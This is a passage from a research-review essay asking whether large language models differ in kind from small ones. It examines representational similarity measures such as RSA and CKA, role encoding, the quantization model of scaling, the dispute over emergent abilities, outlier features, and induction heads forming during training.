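The clearest evidence is that scrambling the words cut the agreement between language models by more than half, though it would not change an average of fixed word vectors. Paraphrasing, which replaces many of the words, barely affected the agreement. So the models' agreement depends on more than which words are present. Scrambling may have lowered agreement partly because models see little scrambled text in training. Wu and Khosla also found smaller drops when they fitted a map between the models instead of using RSA.

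The effect develops across the network's layers. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched almost as well as intact ones and better than paraphrases, but within a few layers the paraphrases matched better than the scrambled sentences. Only the early layers, then, behave much like an average of fixed word vectors.

By contrast, agreement hardly fell when Wu and Khosla swapped the participants in an event, giving model A "The president advised the doctor" and model B "The doctor advised the president". It also hardly fell when they rearranged embedded clauses or reversed the order of two sentences. On these tests, the agreement between language models looks like what averages of fixed word vectors would produce.

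The models may still represent who did what. Wu and Khosla compared 750 sentences on many subjects, and subject matter probably accounts for most of the distance between them. Suppose a sentence's vector is the sum of a topic part of length 10 and a perpendicular role part of length 1, and swapping the roles reverses the role part. The cosine between the original sentence and the swapped one is then (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. The roles could be recovered perfectly from the vector, but swapping them would hardly affect the result of RSA over a varied set of sentences.

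The result for logical scope is harder to interpret because the paired sentences differ in wording as well as logic. One model might receive "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and the other "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". Wu and Khosla take the large drop in similarity to show that the models' shared geometry reflects the logic of the sentence, but an average of static word vectors would also differ between these two sentences.

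Two observations support Wu and Khosla's interpretation. Paraphrases reduced agreement far less than changes in scope did, even though they usually change more words. The effect of scope was also smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle of the network, whereas an effect that came only from the substituted words should be strong from the first layer. A cleaner test would use the same words throughout, as in "Everyone who is not riding is waving" and "Everyone who is riding is not waving". Averages of static word vectors can't distinguish these sentences, so any drop in agreement would have to come from how the models combine the words.

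### Near and distant sentences

Wu and Khosla's version of RSA for nearby sentences ranks all pairs of sentences in each model from closest to farthest. It then correlates the two rankings using only pairs in which one sentence is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in at least one model. As *k* grows, the measure includes more pairs until it becomes ordinary RSA.

On 10,000 sentences of web text, the score rose from about 0.10 at *k* = 50 to 0.31 at *k* = 2,000 and 0.53 for all pairs.

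Some of this gap may be statistical. Close pairs have a narrow range of distances, which lowers the correlation even if the models disagree by the same amount as on other pairs. Suppose model B's distances equal model A's plus random noise, and the noise has 1.6 times the spread of A's distances. The correlation over all pairs is then 0.53. If A's distances among the closest pairs have only a tenth of the noise's spread, the correlation for those pairs is 0.10, even though the noise is no larger there.

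Selecting pairs that are close in either model lowers the score further, because a pair chosen for being close in model A will often be farther apart in model B. Wu and Khosla found the same pattern using weights that decrease gradually with distance in both models, which avoids this second problem but not the first. In one of their simulations, the measure was higher for close pairs (1.00) than for all pairs (0.14), so the method does not necessarily give close pairs a lower score.

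Closeness in meaning has little effect on RSA, unlike closeness in the models' representations. RSA was 0.50 within sets of sentences that expressed the same proposition in different ways, about the same as for unrelated sentences, and 0.52 within sets that posed the same task in different words.

If the gap is real, the representations of language models match best on broad differences in subject matter, which averaged word vectors also capture to some extent, and least on finer distinctions, where context should matter most.

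### Who did what to whom

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, studied roles within single models by comparing sentences on the same subject, so that differences in topic couldn't obscure differences in role. They measured how close the representation of a sentence such as "The lawyer saved the author" was to that of its passive form, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and to that of its reversal, "The author saved the lawyer". They tested two small models, BERT and GPT-2 small, with just over 100 million parameters each, and two larger ones, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B.

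In all four models, the reversal was closer to the original than the passive was, even though the passive has the same meaning as the original. Averaging static word vectors would give the same ordering, since the reversal uses the same words as the original and the passive adds "was" and "by". People who rated the sentences for similarity rated the passive as closer.

Denning and colleagues then looked for the roles in smaller parts of the representations. They wrote sentences about one person giving something to another, using 12 grammatical forms, and trained a simple classifier to tell whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. In most layers the classifier was right less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did no better on the larger models than on the small ones.

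The classifier worked much better on BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word's vector draws on each of the others. Using one head, it reached 79 per cent, including on grammatical forms it had not seen in training. In that head, the verb's vector drew more on the giver than on the receiver in most of the 12 forms. So even a model with 110 million parameters computes something close to the roles, although those roles have little effect on the overall similarity of its sentence vectors. Denning and colleagues tested heads only in BERT, because their method needs a model in which words can draw on later words as well as earlier ones.

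Earlier work had found some grammatical information in the same small model's word vectors. In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) examined BERT-base's vectors for "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly". They built three simple representations of each sentence by joining the GloVe vector for the verb to the GloVe vector for a noun. The noun was the subject ("doctors"), the noun nearer the verb ("cars"), or one that didn't appear in the sentence. They then used RSA to see which representation best matched BERT's vectors for the verb.

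The version with the subject scored 0.524, compared with 0.478 for the nearer noun and 0.440 for the absent one. Pronouns gave a similar result. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", the vector for "himself" reflected "politician" more than "person". When the last word was "him", which can't refer to the politician, "person" had more influence. The differences are small but consistent, and proximity alone doesn't explain them.

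### A difference of kind or of degree?

Lepori and McCoy's experiment illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. They could approximate BERT's vector for "are" by joining two vectors from GloVe, an older model, which is what Chollet means when he says that self-attention recombines existing vectors. But they had to choose the right noun themselves, because GloVe has no way to pick "doctors" over "cars" in that sentence, while BERT's network makes that choice itself. Context adds a way of selecting and combining word vectors according to their place in the sentence.

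A static embedding doesn't capture word order, so the step from static to contextual models meets the definition of a qualitative break. The break isn't especially mysterious, because order was new only to word vectors. Language models that simply counted short sequences of words were sensitive to it long before word2vec. The agreement between models also suggests that much of the older structure remains, since swapping the roles in a sentence hardly changes that agreement and the first layers represent a sentence much as an average of its word vectors would.

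The break between fixed and contextual word vectors has little to do with scale. A larger word2vec would still have one vector per word, and even a small contextual model's vectors can reflect subjects and antecedents. Someone who thinks large language models differ in kind from small ones therefore can't rely on sensitivity to context alone. They would need to find a use of context that small contextual models lack, as Lampinen and colleagues may have done with long conversations.

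There is little evidence on whether models' use of context changes with size. Denning and colleagues found no improvement in how models represent roles between 110 million and 8 billion parameters, but their four models also differ in design and training. Wu and Khosla averaged their results over all pairs of models, which hides any effect of size.

The Pythia models would allow a better test because the six that Hu and colleagues used range from 0.4 to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. Hu and colleagues had no MMLU scores for these models, so they left them out of the comparison with Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating Wu and Khosla's alterations on each size of Pythia would show whether sensitivity to word order and scope grows gradually, appears at some size, or is already present in the smallest model.

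## Could a new kind of representation appear without changing the similarity scores?

The CKA between a small model and a large one can be almost 1 even if the large model has a feature that the small one lacks. Suppose a small model represents each input by a single number with a variance of 9 across the inputs. A large model keeps that number and adds a second one, which has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the first.

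If X and Y are the centred tables for the two models, linear CKA can also take the form

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. With *n* inputs, XᵀX is the single number 9*n*. YᵀX has the entries 9*n* and 0, because the new number is uncorrelated with the old one. YᵀY has 9*n* and *n* on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is *n*√(81 + 1). Therefore

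CKA = 81*n*² / (9*n* × *n*√82) = 9/√82 ≈ 0.994

Yet a linear map from the small model predicts the old number perfectly and the new number not at all, giving an overall R² of 0.90. CKA is closer to 1 because it squares the variances, so the new number, with a ninth of the old number's variance, gets only 1/81 of its weight.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is more sensitive in this example. With 1,000 inputs, *k* = 10 and both numbers following a bell curve, the overlap would be about 0.2. But real representations have many dimensions. If the small model had 100 uncorrelated numbers, each with a variance of 9, adding one with a variance of 1 would leave the overlap at about 0.99.

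Real models also have this imbalance between directions. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models, three directions accounted for 80 per cent of the CKA weight.

CKA can also fall when nothing new has appeared. Suppose two models have the same two uncorrelated features, with variances of 9 and 1 in the small model and 1 and 9 in the large one. Each model's representation can be predicted perfectly from the other's, but their CKA is (9 × 1 + 1 × 9)/82, or 0.22, far below the 0.994 for the model with a new feature.

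### Smooth curves made of small steps

A smooth curve can also be the average of many sudden changes. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that this is why language models' average error falls steadily as they grow. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills, which they call quanta. In their account, a model has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

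If the *k*th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1), the error that remains after learning *n* skills comes from all the later ones. Adding up their frequencies gives

remaining error ∝ *n*^−α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's size, and the error follows a smooth power law even though the model learns each skill all at once.

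Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-bit string was odd or even. Some subtasks were much more common than others. Small networks failed at most subtasks, and larger ones solved more of them, roughly in order from most to least common. Networks learned a given subtask only above a rough threshold size, but the average error across subtasks fell smoothly as network size increased.

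They then examined Pythia language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary vectors. For the first six sizes, α was about 0.083. At that rate, doubling the number of skills removes only about 6 per cent of the remaining error.

Similarity scores could miss even more. Suppose each skill adds one uncorrelated feature, with a variance proportional to how often the model needs that skill. With α = 0.083, a model with 1,000 skills and a model with the same skills plus 1,000 more would have a CKA of about 0.99995.

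Language models fit the theory less neatly than the networks trained on artificial tasks do. The error in predicting some words dropped at one model size, but for most words it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting those words takes several skills. They may be right, but a theory that allows both sudden and gradual curves is hard to test using the curves alone. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast error falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory to derive a formula for how model size and the amount of distinct text together limit what a model learns.

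Even if the theory is right, a new skill doesn't have to involve a new kind of structure. Michaud and colleagues count retrieving a single fact as a skill. By that count, a larger model that knows the populations of a thousand more towns has a thousand new skills, but they are all of a kind that smaller models already have.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* argued that large models suddenly gain new abilities that nobody could predict by extrapolating from small ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers.

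Suppose an answer has five digits and a model must get all of them right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models get larger, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59. The average number of wrong digits falls by the same amount each time, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The same models seem to gain an ability suddenly if we count perfect answers, but improve steadily if we count wrong digits.

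Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. As the models grew, accuracy on multiplication and addition problems with long answers jumped, but the number of wrong digits changed smoothly. With more test questions, they found that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give either full marks or none.

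This could explain why Huh and colleagues found that language models' common-sense scores rose linearly with their similarity to a vision model, while their mathematics scores seemed to jump. In HellaSwag, the common-sense test, a model makes one choice per question, picking the most plausible continuation of a passage. A problem in GSM8K, the mathematics test, takes several steps, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong. If accuracy on each step improved steadily, the share of problems solved would stay low at first and then rise steeply.

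However, the steady rise in similarity doesn't show that this explanation is right. Huh and colleagues measured similarity on captions of Wikipedia images, which seldom require calculation. A model could acquire a new way of representing arithmetic without changing which of those captions it represents as similar.

Other researchers have found jumps that don't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at different points in training on two broad tests of knowledge. The probability they gave to the correct answer, which can change gradually, also began to rise only after their error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total rise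 in performance by the median step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the formula gives 85/10, or 8.5. This is too low to count as a jump, although most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 per cent one.

Averages over training runs can also hide jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point. The models' performance fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, the largest error on any part of the answer. If 10% of runs succeed at one model size, 50% at the next and 90% at the one after that, the average rises steadily even though each model either succeeds or fails.

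By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all, because some appear in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism. Behaviour could jump without such a change, and a new mechanism could develop gradually without causing a jump.

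### When the horizontal axis decides

Whether a change looks sudden can also depend on what researchers plot it against. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that the work on prediction error proposed redefining an emergent ability by error instead of model size, as one that models with higher error lack and models with lower error have.

A good example is "outlier features", a few positions in a model's vectors where the numbers can be 20 times as large as elsewhere. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) came across them while trying to store models' numbers in eight bits, and *LLM.int8()* studies them in models with up to 13 billion parameters. In large models, the outliers stretched the range so far that many of the smaller numbers were rounded to zero.

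Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with these outlier features rose from 65 to 100 per cent, and the share of word positions with them rose from 35 to 75 per cent. But when Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same models by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, the outlier features spread along a smooth exponential curve. Their number also rose consistently as perplexity fell, but it did not rise consistently with model size.

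The models on either side of the jump differ in training data as well as size. The 6-billion-parameter model is EleutherAI's GPT-J, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model is Meta's. Perplexity is therefore more useful than parameter count for comparing them, and the jump seems to be weak evidence about the effect of parameter count.

Outlier features also clearly affect how well a model predicts text. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they occupied only six positions in the vectors, but setting those positions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent. Setting seven random positions to zero raised it by about 0.1 per cent.

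Even so, outlier features don't meet the definition of a qualitative break, because small models have them too. Dettmers and colleagues set their criteria so that the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, had exactly one outlier feature. The outliers appeared in only some layers and texts in small models, but became systematic in large ones.

CKA might not register this change. Large values that varied from one input to another would dominate the score, but CKA first subtracts each position's average, which would remove a large value that was the same for every input. Dettmers and colleagues report that almost all outlier features are either always positive or always negative, so the subtraction would remove at least part of each of these.

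### Breaks during training

Some of the best evidence for sudden internal change comes from following one model through training rather than comparing models of different sizes. The best-known case is the induction head, a component that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A B C and later A B, the head attends to the first occurrence and helps the model predict C.

Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure of learning from context changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, when induction heads formed. The model's overall error showed only a small bump.

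To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the network so that the heads could work with one layer instead of the usual two. One-layer models then learned from context in a way they otherwise never did, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier in training.

Ordinary one-layer models never acquire this ability and deeper ones do, which is a real break between models. But the break is between one layer and two, far below the size of any large language model, so it can't separate today's small models from large ones.

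More recent work suggests that for simple abilities of this kind, size mainly affects when and how reliably a model learns them. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but only some did at smaller sizes. The successful runs learned the task at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

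In each run, the probability of the right answer rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart. When Baherwani and colleagues put the attention patterns of the later version's 16 most influential heads into the earlier version, the earlier version gained most of the improvement. An attention pattern determines which words a head draws on, so the earlier version already had most of the vectors it needed but was not combining them correctly. This fits Chollet's view that self-attention recombines existing vectors, and it shows why comparing vectors might miss a new ability.

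A model can change suddenly even when its individual components change gradually. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. But *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produced, shifted abruptly at the same point in training.

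Models of very different sizes also go through similar phases during training. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined over 1,400 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early on, the probability a model gave to a word mostly followed how common the word was. It then followed how often the word occurs after the previous word, then after the previous two, and so on. The same sequence appeared in transformers and two other designs.

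Three simple quantities explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in these probabilities: a word's frequency, how often it follows the preceding few words, and the similarity of its fastText vector to those of the words before it. This strongly supports continuity in everyday prediction, both between model sizes and with older methods. Larger models differed in degree, moving further from the simplest statistics.

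But the 98 per cent figure has the same weakness as the CKA of 0.994. Most words in ordinary sentences don't require a model to solve an equation or follow a long argument, so an ability that matters only for the few that do could account for very little of the total variation.

### Similar representations, different answers

Usama and Chang tested 14 models on harder material, 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They found that the models had similar representations but reasoned differently. CKA dropped sharply after the point where a model's success becomes predictable, and it was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

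The second result partly reflects the difficulty of the problems, since models are more likely to disagree on hard problems, where CKA was higher anyway. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA on GSM8K of 0.89 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

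The size of the drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is also uncertain. A separate comparison in the same paper gave a CKA of 0.917 between the models' deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The scores may depend heavily on how the researchers divide and pair the layers. The finding that models with very similar representations can give different answers doesn't depend on that drop.

The study shows that two models can have a high CKA and still differ in ways that affect the answer. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, switching off a single attention head changed up to 63 per cent of its correct answers. CKA compares whole vectors, so it can't show whether two models divide the work among their heads in the same way. The study doesn't show a break between small and large models, because its similarity scores are averages over pairs of all sizes.

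Networks with identical outputs can also organise their work differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the position of a point and gives its colour, so the finished picture shows everything the network can do. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The second had the same layout, and the researchers used gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, to train it to copy the first one's picture.

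The two networks produce pictures that look the same, but their internal patterns are very different. The left and right halves of the skull are symmetrical from an early layer onwards in the bred network, but only at the final layer in the trained one. Changing a single weight in the bred network might widen the mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it distorted the whole picture.

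Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. They point out that GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but got the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. A model with one general method of adding should get the same total whatever the objects are. The example is suggestive, but GPT-3 may have had a general method and applied it unreliably. The two skull networks are tiny and the same size, so comparing them gives no direct evidence about scale.

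A large model could differ from a small one in a way that is easy to miss. The small model might use separate methods to add pencils and to add chickens, while the large one uses a single method for both. If both gave the same answers to familiar questions, comparing their outputs or final layers would show almost no difference. Comparing their middle layers might reveal the change in method. Neither comparison would show what happens when someone changes a weight, so researchers have to test that directly.

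### The defender's reply

A defender of continuity can accept all these examples and still ask for evidence that such a break has occurred in real language models. The fact that CKA could miss a new feature is not evidence that one exists. Critics who say that a break is too small to appear in CKA, nearest neighbours or any other comparison of geometry need to find it some other way, because otherwise no result could count against their claim.

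This is a fair demand, and researchers could meet it by linearly predicting the large model's representations from the small model's and examining what the prediction misses. In the example at the start of this section, it would miss the new number entirely, which accounts for 10 per cent of the large model's variance.

Some of the remainder will be specific to one training run, so the test needs a second large model for comparison. Suppose the small model predicts 90 per cent of the first large model's variance and the second large model predicts 97 per cent. Then the two large models share at least 7 per cent of that variance in a form that a linear map can't recover from the small model. The inputs also have to require the ability being tested, since picture captions, for example, are unlikely to reveal a new way of doing arithmetic.

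A remainder could still be derivable from the old structure. For example, the new number could be the square of the old one, rescaled and with its average subtracted. If the old number were distributed symmetrically around zero, the two would be uncorrelated, so a linear map would miss the new number completely, but a quadratic function would predict it exactly. A defender of continuity could reasonably call that a refinement, although the large model would have computed something that the small one had left implicit.

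Researchers also need to intervene in the model to find out whether it uses the remainder. They could remove the remainder and compare the damage with that from removing random directions of the same strength, as Dettmers and colleagues did with outlier features. Or they could transplant the new component into a model that lacks the ability, as Baherwani and colleagues did between two stages of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends such interventions as evidence that an ability depends on a new mechanism, along with checks that the ability doesn't disappear under a different metric, prompt or selection of test questions.

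Finally, the researchers would have to show that small models lack the feature. Testing a single small model isn't enough, because some of the small Pythia models learned to continue the list of numbers and others of the same size did not. If even one small model in ten had the feature, small and large models would differ in how often they learn it.
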